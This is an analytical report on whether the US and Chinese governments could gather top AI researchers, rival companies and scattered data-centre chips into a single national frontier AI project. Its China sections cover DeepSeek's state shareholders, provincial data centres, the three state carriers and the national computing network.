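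That campaign was about working hours, and there's no comparable public evidence of how Chinese researchers feel about military AI or a state-run merger. Beijing could probably get nearly all of them to turn up, but it's less certain that it could get their best work. A travel ban wouldn't stop a researcher who disliked the project from following every instruction while keeping a promising idea for a later job.

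### Pay, war and automated research

Money would solve part of the problem in both countries. Most federal salaries in the United States stop at around $200,000 a year, far below what leading labs pay, but a lead lab working under contract could pay its own rates. In 2025 Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. A government wouldn't need to offer everyone that much. Paying 300 essential people $10 million each would cost $3 billion, much less than the $13 billion to $28 billion needed to rent a million chips for a 100-day run. But no bonus would have changed Mayrhofer's mind, and researchers who are already rich from their shares may care more about what the project is for.

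A war or a major attack could persuade more of them. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Joseph Rotblat left in 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up, and is the only scientist known to have quit for reasons of conscience. AI researchers might likewise join a national effort if there were clear evidence that China was about to gain a dangerous lead. A president's claim that China might gain one would be less convincing, especially to researchers who think American and Chinese AI would be about equally dangerous.

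American labs also employ people who aren't American. Liguori is an Italian who lived in London, and Mayrhofer, an Austrian, feared that the US government would use Google's AI against Europeans like him. An appeal to American patriotism wouldn't persuade either of them, and a conflict between the United States and Europe could make people like them less willing to help.

Automated research could leave a government with fewer people to persuade. Staff at leading labs told Harris and Harris in February 2025 that AI had written as much as half of their lab's code, and by June 2026 Anthropic was reporting that Claude wrote the large majority of the company's code. A project with good models could quickly replace some engineers who left. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that shrinking workforces had already made protest harder.

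But automation makes the remaining people more important. If 30 people direct work that once needed 300, losing ten of them does much more damage than it would have before. Somebody still has to choose the experiments and notice when a model's results are wrong. Replacing objectors with AI would also be a step towards what the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" feared, so it might drive out some of the people a government most needed to keep.

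## Can Beijing make rival Chinese AI firms work together?

Beijing could probably get China's leading AI companies to sign a pooling agreement within weeks, because they all need its goodwill. Getting them to hand over their best chips and engineers would be much harder. When the government has asked them to cooperate, they have mostly agreed to write standards together or work with a state laboratory, and have kept their own models separate. The government may not want to push them further, since competition has brought Chinese models close to American ones.

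### What each company would lose

The table below takes ByteDance's market share from Caixin Global (2025), Alibaba's budget from another Caixin Global article published the same month, and Zhipu's chip count from Chen (2026), *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands*, in the state-run Global Times.

| Company | Chips | Models and customers | What it would lose by sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
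| Alibaba | Designs its own chips; in 2025 planned to spend over 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI hardware in three years | Qwen; cloud customers | Computing time it could sell |
| ByteDance | Large clusters, some of them rented abroad | Doubao; nearly half of all calls to AI models on China's public clouds in 2024 | Its lead in usage |
| Tencent | Its own cloud | Hunyuan, and DeepSeek's model in its Yuanbao app | Freedom to choose the model that suits its apps |
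| Huawei | Makes Ascend chips and runs a cloud business | Pangu; mainly businesses and governments | Chips it could sell or use itself |
| DeepSeek | Building data centres with money raised in 2026 | V4 models; customers who want low prices | The methods that keep its prices low |
| Moonshot | Probably rents most of its chips | Kimi | Its independence, shortly before a planned share sale |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Ran one model on 100,000 Chinese chips | GLM | Its experience with those chips |

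Chips have become too expensive for firms to lend casually. Li Zhaofeng (2026) reports in *国产大模型的黄仁勋变量* that the Chinese price of a server with eight Nvidia B300s passed 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in November, five times the price at the start of the year, and that buyers couldn't find a steady supply. At that price, the 105.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in the autumn would buy about 42,000 chips. Two researchers at large companies said in interviews for the article that their teams had enough chips for now. A researcher at an independent lab said it could take him half a day to secure a server or two for an experiment. Pooling would therefore move chips from the large companies to the independent labs, and the large companies would have trouble replacing them.

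The companies are also competing on price. Semafor's *China's AI giants target enterprise profits* reported in August that a price war was threatening their margins after Alibaba and DeepSeek released cheap new models. When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, shares in competitors MiniMax and Z.ai fell, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Some people now talk of a "DeepSeek death zone", where a company that is neither better nor cheaper than DeepSeek will struggle to survive. If DeepSeek shared how it keeps costs down, its competitors could use the same methods to undercut it.

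Chinese AI firms also hire one another's researchers. CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* reports that Guo Daya left DeepSeek for ByteDance in early 2026 for much higher pay, and that Wang Bingxuan went to Tencent. It argues that DeepSeek took outside money mainly to keep its staff, because share options are hard to value until investors have set a price for the company. A joint project would put DeepSeek's remaining researchers in daily contact with the companies trying to hire them.

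Rivals do cooperate when both sides gain. Tencent built DeepSeek's model into its Yuanbao app in early 2025, and the app's daily users rose twentyfold in March. Tencent has since invested 20 billion yuan in DeepSeek. Meituan, which also trains its own models, has invested too, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Neither company had to give up its own models or chips.

The number of companies that Beijing would have to bring together is changing too. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that the market is consolidating, with more than 100 models on show at Shanghai's annual AI conference in 2025 and far fewer a year later. But Osawa reports in *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* that three prominent companies from other parts of the technology industry have started developing their own models. A pooled project would have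 fewer small developers to bring in, but some of the new entrants are rich enough to refuse to join.

### Huawei as supplier and competitor

A pooled project could hardly leave out Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. But Huawei competes with most of the companies that would use its chips. In the second quarter of 2025 it had 2 percent of the world cloud market, the same share as Tencent and half of Alibaba's, according to Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. It also develops its own models. When its Ascend chips are in short supply, Huawei decides whether they go to a competitor or to its own cloud.

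Developers often need help from Huawei's engineers to train on Ascend chips, and those engineers learn a lot about unreleased models in the process. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Huawei had sent a team to DeepSeek's offices. DeepSeek still couldn't complete a successful training run on Ascend, so it went back to Nvidia's chips for training. In July 2025, an anonymous group had accused Huawei of deriving one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it, but such suspicions give other developers a reason to keep its engineers away from their best work.

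Alibaba and Baidu want to depend on Huawei as little as possible. RSIS, a research school in Singapore, notes that both invest heavily in their own chips and cloud platforms. If a national project used only Huawei's Ascend chips, it would strengthen a competitor and leave Alibaba's and Baidu's chip designers with less to do. If it used every firm's chips, its engineers would have to maintain several software stacks.

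Huawei's chips are also not good enough to make the choice easy. Graylin heard repeatedly at the Shanghai conference that they were about two generations behind the best foreign chips. Chinese companies still trained their frontier models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class hardware, which they used through partners abroad.

### The government's powers over private companies

The Communist Party's constitution requires a party organisation wherever at least three full members work, so every large AI company has one. In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A private company's committee normally has no such formal role, but it gives officials a direct way to tell managers what Beijing wants. A party secretary could ask Alibaba to lend chips to a national project, though Alibaba's executives would still choose which chips.

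Some private companies have also sold state investors a special management share, typically 1 percent of a subsidiary. It is the Chinese version of Washington's golden share in U.S. Steel. In 2021 an investor backed by the internet regulator bought 1 percent of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds important licences for ByteDance's Chinese apps, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. The state has used these shares mainly to supervise news and video. A single director can report on a company's plans and object to them, but can't order the company to give its chips to a competitor.

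Officials could put pressure on AI companies by withholding licences. Since August 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their models before offering them to the Chinese public. A delay would hurt a company with a popular chatbot, though it could still train unreleased models. Refusing a company permission to list its shares might be a stronger threat. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai Stock Exchange stopped the payments company Ant Group from going public. DeepSeek and Moonshot are preparing share sales.

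Beijing can also influence which chips companies buy. In September 2025 the internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, according to the Financial Times. Officials could favour a lead lab in the same way, by approving its imports first and steering Chinese-made chips toward it. This might be the least disruptive way to pool compute, because the country's stock of chips is growing quickly. 香港01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年* reports an official figure of 177 percent growth in the year to June 2026. At that rate, chips less than a year old make up almost two thirds of the total, so a lab that received most of the new ones could soon overtake its rivals without taking any chips they already have. Officials would have less influence over chips that companies rent abroad.

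Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle in China than in the United States. The Anti-Monopoly Law lets the regulator exempt some joint research from its ban on agreements between competitors, and approve a merger that is in the public interest. The regulator could also threaten companies that refuse to cooperate with an antitrust case. It opened one against Alibaba in December 2020 for making merchants sell only on its platform, and fined it 18.2 billion yuan less than four months later. But the regulator has also used the law to prevent concentration, as in July 2021, when it stopped Tencent from merging Huya and DouYu, China's two largest video-game streaming companies.

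The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 would give the government far more power in a war or similar emergency. Once the legislature's standing committee has decided on mobilisation, officials can requisition facilities, equipment and sites, and call up most working-age adults for defence-related work. Owners can claim compensation for losses. These powers would cover data centres and probably engineers. The law doesn't mention model weights, but a Chinese company would have little chance of blocking an order to hand them over in court. The main drawback is that a mobilisation order would suggest to other governments that China was preparing for war.

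### How much of DeepSeek the state owns

Graylin wrote after the Shanghai conference that DeepSeek was "now partially state-owned". That is correct, but the state's stake is small and carries very few votes.

DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan in its first outside funding round, in June 2026. Tencent and the other commercial investors had to invest through a partnership controlled by the founder, Liang Wenfeng, and received no votes. The state's National AI Industry Investment Fund contributed only about 1 billion yuan but reportedly invested in DeepSeek directly. According to CIW, the fund got voting rights and could sell its shares at any time, while the others had to wait five years. stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein* notes that Reuters could not verify this account. At the valuation of $52 billion to $59 billion that CIW gives, the fund bought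 about 0.25 percent of the company.

State investors put in much more that autumn, supplying about 27 percent of the 105.5 billion yuan raised in the second round, according to 东方财富网's summary of a report by The Information. These investors included the insurer China Life and two of the state carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that both carriers appear in the company registry.

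The 27 percent is a share of the money raised, not of DeepSeek. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the second-round investors together own 17.265 percent of the company through a holding partnership and have no votes. If each investor's share is proportional to what it paid, the state investors in that partnership own about 4.7 percent of DeepSeek. Adding the fund's earlier investment brings the state's total to about 5 percent.

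Liang controlled about 84 percent of DeepSeek before the first round, and the terms of both rounds let him keep nearly all the votes. The state fund has too few votes to outvote him. It may have other rights that the company hasn't published, such as a veto over a foreign sale.

CIW may be right to conclude that a company doing business with DeepSeek is in effect dealing with both Liang and Beijing, but the government's influence comes mostly from powers it would have without owning any shares. DeepSeek hopes to list in early 2027, according to City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding Round*, and needs regulators' approval to do so. It also needs permission for its leading staff to travel and to import restricted chips.

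Graylin reports that central and local governments both want shares in AI start-ups, but that companies planning to expand abroad often resist because foreign customers may distrust a state-owned supplier.

### What happened when the state asked for cooperation

In November 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-recognition company iFlytek as the first members of a "national team" for AI. By August 2019 the team had 15 members. Each was to build a platform that other companies could use in one field, such as self-driving cars for Baidu and medical imaging for Tencent. The members didn't have to share chips or train a model together, and they didn't stay in their assigned fields. Alibaba and Tencent both kept developing self-driving technology.

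A similar group for large language models formed in July 2023. Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba, iFlytek, China Mobile and the security company Qihoo 360 agreed to help write national standards under the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. MERICS doubted whether companies would put competition aside to share resources.

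Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen came closer to pooling. The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded it in 2018 to bring together researchers, money and computing power from the state, universities and industry. Its main cluster had 4,096 Huawei Ascend 910 chips, with roughly the computing power of 1,000 H100s.

| Model | Participants | Compute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α, April 2021 | Huawei and Peng Cheng, with academic researchers | 2,048 Ascend 910 chips | 200 billion parameters |
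| ERNIE 3.0 Titan, December 2021 | Baidu and Peng Cheng | Thousands of AI processors, including the laboratory's Ascend chips | 260 billion parameters |
| PengCheng Mind, 2023 | Peng Cheng, using Huawei's software | The laboratory's Ascend cluster | 200 billion parameters |

Huawei and Baidu each worked with the laboratory but didn't build a model together. They used different training frameworks and later sold competing models, Huawei's Pangu and Baidu's Ernie. The laboratory gave each company extra chips for a while but didn't change the competition between them.

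The models were large for their time. PanGu-α had more parameters than the 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3, but its developers trained the full version on much less text and tested mainly smaller versions. Baidu's researchers reported that ERNIE 3.0 Titan beat earlier models on 68 language datasets. This is better evidence of quality, although it comes from the model's own developers.

Private companies soon overtook the laboratory. In 2024 DeepSeek trained its V3 model without a partner, using 2,048 Nvidia H800s that had about twice the computing power of the laboratory's cluster. PengCheng Mind never seriously competed with DeepSeek's models or Qwen. By August 2026 the laboratory was working on a fibre link between data centres in Shenzhen and Guizhou.

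Another state-backed project helped train future competitors. In 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence brought more than 100 researchers together to build Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters. The researchers learned from one another, but the government didn't keep them on one team. Tang Jie, who led the work, is now Zhipu's chief scientist, and Yang Zhilin, who contributed to Wu Dao, founded Moonshot.

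Alliances between chipmakers and model developers have more limited aims. In July 2025 the developer StepFun and about ten chip and infrastructure companies, including Huawei and Biren, formed the Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance to make their products work together. Such cooperation is now fairly common. Chen reports that more than ten Chinese chipmakers had already adapted SenseTime's SenseNova Loop-9B model to their chips when SenseTime released it on 17 November 2026.

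That took less work than preparing several kinds of chip to train a frontier model, because SenseTime's model is small and already trained. Chen also cites a government research institute's finding that moving models between Chinese chips is still expensive. Sun Guoliang, a senior vice president of the chipmaker MetaX, said in April that poor coordination across the industry was a bigger obstacle than the gap in chip technology, according to 聯合新聞網's *只有領軍業者能存活 陸GPU大咖沐曦股份副總裁：GPU賽道加速收斂*. Sun has some reason to exaggerate the problem, because MetaX would benefit if more developers adapted their software to Chinese chips, but the institute has less.

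### Chinese arguments for and against a single model

In 2024, Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a delegate to China's national political advisory body, argued for a state-led effort. He said the "battle of a hundred models" had spread computing resources too thinly and delayed "sovereign-level foundation models". MERICS quotes his proposal that the state form teams as it had for "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite.

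Chinese chip industry leaders made a similar appeal in March 2026, according to 鉅亨網's *丟掉幻想！中國半導體龍頭聯名疾呼* (2026). They wanted the state to direct money and staff into a Chinese version of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. They complained that their industry was small, scattered and full of near-identical competitors. Almost half of the country's 3,626 chip design companies, they said, had annual sales below 10 million yuan. Their argument is weaker for AI models, because several Chinese companies already make good models, while none sells a machine like ASML's best.

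In 2024, Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, thought the rush to build models had wasted a great deal of compute but had also given China the ability to catch up. In Li Zhaofeng's article, a researcher at an independent lab was sure that his company could train a model by putting all its chips into one run, but said that if the run failed, the whole research programme would fall behind. A national project would take the same risk with many companies' chips.

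China's leaders have talked more about coordinating AI firms than merging them. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for AI development to use the "new whole-of-nation system", in which the state directs companies, universities and laboratories toward a national goal. According to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. In July 2025 Xi asked whether every province needed to develop industries such as AI and computing power. This was a complaint about duplicated spending by local governments and didn't imply that the leading developers should merge.

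### Does Beijing prefer competition, or can't it end it?

One explanation for the lack of pooling is that Beijing could merge the companies quickly but prefers to let them compete. It has imposed larger changes on private business. In July 2021 it ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects to become non-profits, which destroyed most of a huge industry within months. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus. Competition has also produced results. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026, the American researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that China's lag had shrunk from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. If Beijing thinks its companies are catching up, it has little reason to disrupt them.

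The other explanation is that companies would appear to comply while keeping their best people and chips for themselves. In September 2021 regulators told Tencent and Alibaba to stop blocking links to each other's services. Tencent opened WeChat to outside links in stages, and Alibaba's Taobao didn't widely accept WeChat's payment system until September 2024. Letting customers pay with a competitor's app is a much smaller concession than giving that competitor a data centre. RSIS also cites reports of low use in government-backed data centres, which suggest that local officials can meet targets for computing power without building much that developers want.

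Local governments could also slow the effort. DeepSeek and Alibaba are based in Hangzhou, Tencent and Huawei in Shenzhen, and ByteDance, Zhipu and Moonshot in Beijing. Graylin reports that China's leaders judge local officials partly on jobs, tax revenue and innovation. A merger that moved Moonshot's researchers to Hangzhou would make Beijing's city officials look worse on all three, so they would have good reason to argue against the move.

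Both explanations are probably partly right. Beijing's clearest successes were bans, and officials can easily check whether Ant has listed its shares or whether Meta still owns Manus. It would be much harder to tell whether Alibaba had sent its best 50 engineers to a national project or 50 others with equally good titles. Chips would be easier to count, but a company could still delay a transfer by claiming that it needed them for its customers.

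Even a demand that affects all companies equally can take time to settle. In the summer of 2026 the commerce ministry and the state planning agency met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. Officials also discussed restricting who could fund AI start-ups. In July the scope of the limits was still under discussion, and lab leaders told Graylin that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing their weights. A pooled project would cause a worse dispute, because some companies would gain at others' expense.

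If Beijing chose a lead lab, DeepSeek might be the easiest to build around. Tencent, China Mobile, China Telecom and SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, already own small parts of it and would profit if it succeeded. Alibaba and ByteDance are not among its reported investors, but they have many of the chips the project would need, so the government would have to offer them a share of the result or order them to take part.

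## Can the clusters of China's provinces and state carriers be joined?

The Chinese government is already linking local and state-owned data centres so that customers can rent spare chips in other parts of the country. Training one frontier model across those sites would be much harder, because most are small and many have old or incompatible chips. Sending new chips to one large site would probably be faster, but the government would have to take those chips from private companies that were expecting them.

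### Why nearly every province has its own AI data centres

A data centre can help a local official's career even if it has few customers. Construction adds to the area's investment and growth figures, and brings some of the jobs and tax revenue that count in officials' assessments. Local governments keep half of the value-added tax that companies in their area pay. Many also have spare land, because developers have bought much less since the housing market slumped in 2021.

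In early 2024, officials at some of these centres told the Chinese business magazine Caijing that their cities were building them to attract investment, recruit skilled people and modernise local industry, according to a translation by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. A district of Harbin approved a centre costing 460 million yuan (about $65 million). Nanchang planned one for 450 million, Changchun one for 480 million and Qingdao one for 1.77 billion. Equipping the centres can also help local factories, because Huawei sells many of its Ascend servers through manufacturers with provincial backing, such as Huakun Zhenyu in Sichuan and Xiangjiang Kunpeng in Hunan.

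Cities then subsidise the customers. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the nonprofit SCSP, describes "compute vouchers" that cover part of a company's bill. Hangzhou set aside 50 million yuan a year to help small firms buy computing time. Shanghai offers developers a 10 percent rent subsidy if they train large models on chips in Shanghai, so a data centre in Guizhou has to be more than 10 percent cheaper to win the same customer.

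American export controls scattered the chips further. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu bought large numbers of Nvidia's best chips until Washington cut off legal sales in October 2023. Caijing reported that the leading companies mostly avoided smuggled chips for fear of American sanctions, while prices rose to four or five times what Nvidia charged. Companies that had made monosodium glutamate, dyes or textiles saw an opportunity and began renting out servers.

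By March 2025, Strider and SCSP had identified 207 Chinese AI data centres, of which 106 were operating and 101 were only announced. Every province-level region except Tibet had at least one. The 184 with a published capacity totalled more than 750 exaflops, or about 4 each. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, which takes about 1,000 H100s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Even after the announced sites were finished, the average site would therefore have the computing power of about 4,000 H100s.

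The benefits to the host regions are uncertain. Residents of Gui'an, a new district in the mountains of Guizhou, told AFP that data centres had brought roads and nearby jobs, according to The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI*. Guizhou's economy grew an average of 7.4 percent a year over the past decade, but its wages grew more slowly than those of almost any other province. Wages depend on much more than data centres, so this is weak evidence against the centres' benefits. But Guizhou is heavily indebted and has already paid for roads and power lines, so it has good reason to keep its data centres under local control.

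### Eastern Data, Western Computing

Eastern Data, Western Computing is the central government's attempt to bring order to this construction. It began in February 2022 with eight regional hubs containing ten clusters of data centres. Work that could tolerate a delay would go to places like Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia, which have cheap electricity and cool weather. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, calls it China's fourth national project for moving resources across the country, after those for water, electricity and gas. The eight hubs had received 43.5 billion yuan of direct investment by June 2024.

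Moving data was expensive. Hanso cites a price of 160,000 yuan a month for a private 1-gigabit-per-second line, which could make up three quarters of the cost of some jobs. Some lines also took long detours. Data from the Qingyang cluster in Gansu first travelled west to Lanzhou, then back east through Xi'an.

Many centres therefore had too few customers. Many were idle or running at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, which summarises a Reuters report from July 2025. Their developers had expected state companies and government agencies to buy more computing time. In the 18 months before that report, more than 100 projects had fallen through, compared with 11 in all of 2023. A Beijing industry association found that customers were using only 34 to 41 percent of the racks in the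 Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters, and that many western centres mostly stored data. Chinese analysts began calling the programme "Eastern Data, Western Storage".

China had idle data centres in 2025 and a severe shortage of AI chips in 2026, partly because demand rose quickly in between and partly because developers don't want many of the idle chips. The *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, notes that some centres have dated Nvidia chips or unreliable Chinese ones, and others are too small or remote. Some racks counted as idle may also contain no chips.

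The central planners have tried several times to limit local construction. In December 2023 they banned large new data centres outside the hubs and clusters and wanted the hubs to get 60 percent of new computing capacity. In 2025 they banned small centres that local authorities paid for, and began asking for purchase contracts before approving others. Zhongwei changed its own incentives to reward builders only after they had found customers and installed equipment.

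In mid-2026 the planning commission and two other agencies reportedly went further, with guidance that would stop local governments and state companies from building centres below 300 million yuan, 1,000 racks and 2,500 kilowatts. Medium-sized projects would need approval in advance, and large ones would have to be in the national hubs. A developer that misreported a centre's size couldn't propose another for three years. The agencies haven't published the document, and Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) treated the guidance as a rumour.

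If the reported limits are right, they would block the smallest projects. Most of those on Caijing's list cost more than 300 million yuan and would only need permission. Local enthusiasm hadn't faded either. That July, *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) described a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties were winning data centres from some major cities.

### How many of the chips could join a frontier run

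China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Chinese officials usually count AI capacity in 16-bit arithmetic. If they did so here, the total equals about 2.2 million H100s. Independent estimates for the end of 2025 were equivalent to 1.8 to 2 million H100s, so the official total doesn't look inflated.

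The regional figures are harder to trust. Hanso's numbers for seven of the eight hubs in 2024 add up to 278 exaflops, more than the national total of 268 that September. Some local governments had probably counted in 16-bit arithmetic, while the national figure was in 32-bit. Reaching 50 exaflops takes about 50,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and about 750,000 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

The table below assumes 16-bit arithmetic throughout. The Qingyang target comes from *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026), and the Chongqing target comes from a plan the city government issued in June 2026. The China Mobile figure comes from MERICS's *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage*.

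| Site or region | Reported capacity | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| One China Mobile centre, about 2024 | 1 exaflop, from nearly 4,000 chips | 1,000 |
| Ningxia, end of 2024 | 31 exaflops | 31,000 |
| Qingyang, end of 2024 | 50 exaflops | 50,000 |
| Guizhou, 2024 | 55 exaflops | 55,000 |
| Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Epoch AI's estimate | 81,000 |
| Chongqing, target for 2027 | 100 exaflops available for scheduling | 100,000 |
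| Qingyang, target for 2026 | More than 150 exaflops | 150,000 |

Most of these figures are totals for a city or province, covering many buildings and owners. The Horinger cluster alone includes data centres of Huawei, all three state carriers and several banks. A bank's data centre counts towards a region's capacity but is of little use for a training run.

Suppose a cluster's reported capacity is equal to 50,000 H100s. If two fifths of it consists of old chips or chips without fast connections, 30,000 are left. If only half of those belong to the same chip family, an engineer who wants to avoid mixing software can use 15,000. If a third of these are under contract to other customers, the project can start with 10,000. These proportions are invented, but each problem is common in China, and together they can easily remove most of a cluster's reported capacity. Ten thousand H100s would have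 been more than enough to train DeepSeek's V3 model in 2024, but OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million by the end of 2025.

### Three state carriers that compete

The three state carriers look like the easiest owners to bring together. The government controls them all, and they run most of China's long-distance fibre as well as large data centres. But each has its own cloud platform and family of AI models.

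| Carrier | Cloud platform | AI models | Share of China's dedicated cloud market, first half of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Telecom | Tianyi Cloud | Xingchen | 18.7% |
| China Mobile | Mobile Cloud | Jiutian | 12.0% |
| China Unicom | Unicom Cloud | Yuanjing | 10.3% |

Caijing quotes the market shares from the research company IDC. A dedicated cloud reserves equipment for one customer, often on the customer's premises. Government agencies and state companies like this arrangement because they can keep their data close and count the equipment as an asset. But it also divides chips into small private pools, and nobody else can use a customer's chips when they are idle.

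The government created this competition deliberately. It founded China Unicom in 1994 to challenge the old telecom monopoly, and it reorganised the industry into today's three companies in 2008. The agency that holds the state's shares assesses each company's results separately, and all three also have private shareholders. An executive at China Mobile who lent chips to China Telecom would therefore help a rival and hurt China Mobile's results.

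Beijing can overrule the state carriers' executives far more easily than the founder of a private company. In 2015 it had the heads of China Telecom and China Unicom swap jobs. The carriers have also pooled their phone masts in a joint company, China Tower. If the government told the carriers to reserve their best AI data centres for a national project, they would probably do it.

But the carriers may not have many of the chips the project would need. MERICS reported in about 2024 that each was spending more than 10 billion yuan on AI servers. China Mobile had 12 AI computing centres, which together would have matched only about 12,000 H100s if all were as large as the one in the table.

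They have expanded since then. China Mobile has contracts for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centres and is building gigawatt-sized parks, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). With hardware as efficient as OpenAI's, 7 gigawatts could power about 6.4 million H100-equivalents, around three times as many as all of China had in June 2026. Most of the contracted capacity must therefore be electricity and floor space for chips China Mobile doesn't yet have.

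The carriers' engineers have some relevant experience. China Telecom announced in 2024 that it had trained models with more than 100 billion parameters entirely on Chinese chips. But none of the carriers' models has been nearly as popular as DeepSeek or Qwen, and Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS worried that separate carrier models could waste scarce computing power. Chinese AI would lose little if a national project asked the carriers to stop training their own models, though the freed chips would mostly be useful for work other than the main training run.

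### The 2 trillion yuan plan

On 9 June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the planning commission and other agencies were drafting a plan that would give the carriers a much larger role. The government would spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres, most of them run by China Mobile, China Telecom and other state firms. At least 80 percent of the technology, including the AI chips, would come from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Government bonds would provide most of the money, and officials hoped to connect the sites by 2028.

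Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the plan was at an early stage and that the total excluded spending by companies like Alibaba and Tencent. It was unclear how the network would work alongside those companies' data centres. No ministry had confirmed the plan when *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported on it that day.

Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already predicted investment of this size, about 2 trillion yuan, when they presented guidelines for national data infrastructure in January 2025. Hanso's account of the same presentation includes similar dates, with large and medium-sized cities covered by 2028 and the main construction finished in 2029. Bloomberg's report added the carriers' central role and the 80 percent rule.

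Two official figures followed, but they measure different things. One comes from Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) and the other from the industry ministry's new five-year plan, as reported by China Daily.

| Announced or reported | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 2 trillion yuan over five years | All investment that officials expected data infrastructure to bring |
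| June 2026 (Bloomberg) | About 2 trillion yuan over five years | State-led data centres and their connections, without private companies' spending |
| July 2026 | 4 trillion yuan, 2026–2030 | New direct investment in computing networks, mainly by companies |
| September 2026 | 3.8 trillion yuan by the end of 2030 | Information infrastructure |

A spokesperson for the planning commission said that companies would do most of the investing, and presumably some of them would be private. The July figure therefore doesn't mean that the government doubled its budget in seven weeks.

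The 2 trillion yuan reported by Bloomberg would be 400 billion a year if spread evenly over five years. Alibaba, one of China's richest AI developers, invested 126 billion in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank. The carriers' network could therefore receive about three times as much a year as Alibaba invested, though some of the money would pay for fibre. Trivium China puts the network's funding at roughly $60 billion a year, which is still small compared with $760 billion for the largest American cloud companies in 2026.

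The 80 percent rule would make the carriers' hardware even less like that of the private labs, which have trained their frontier models largely on Nvidia chips. Chinese chips also differ from one another. Nine types passed a government security review in May 2026, including chips from Huawei, Alibaba, Biren and Moore Threads. If carriers in different provinces bought different types, the government would own a large network of chips that couldn't easily work together. It could avoid this by choosing one or two suppliers, but that would anger the other suppliers and the provinces where they are based.

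### How the national computing network works

The network has to identify free chips, match them with customers, send the chips the work and divide the payment.

A data centre first registers the type and number of its chips, their memory, the software they run and the price, then reports how busy the chips are. The industry ministry announced in September 2026 that it could monitor computing capacity across the country. This alone would help a government that wanted to pool chips, because it would know where they are. But the reports come from operators and local governments that have a reason to overstate their capacity, and the rumoured penalty for misreporting suggests that some have done so.

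Next, a scheduler chooses a centre for each job. Suppose an animation studio in Shanghai needs 64 chips for ten hours. The scheduler rules out centres whose chips can't run the studio's software, then compares the rest by price, delay and free capacity. If it chooses Guizhou, the studio sends its program and files there. A terabyte of files would take a little over two hours on a 1-gigabit line. The Guizhou centre runs the job and returns the finished film. The platform records the chip-hours used, charges the studio, and pays the centre and the network operator.

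In 2025 the industry ministry was developing such a platform with the three carriers. By September 2026 a national service platform was connecting to platforms in 31 provincial-level regions, Xinhua reported. Its marketplace had more than 200 providers and over 10,000 business users. China had built more than 70 high-capacity routes between computing hubs and other important regions, and had approved 17 regional nodes where networks could connect.

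Most of the planned customers are small companies. In April the ministry encouraged pools of computing power for small and medium-sized companies, according to GMT8 Press' *Encouraging the establishment of dedicated computing power pools* (2026). Officials have also proposed "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks", where such companies could buy capacity as needed.

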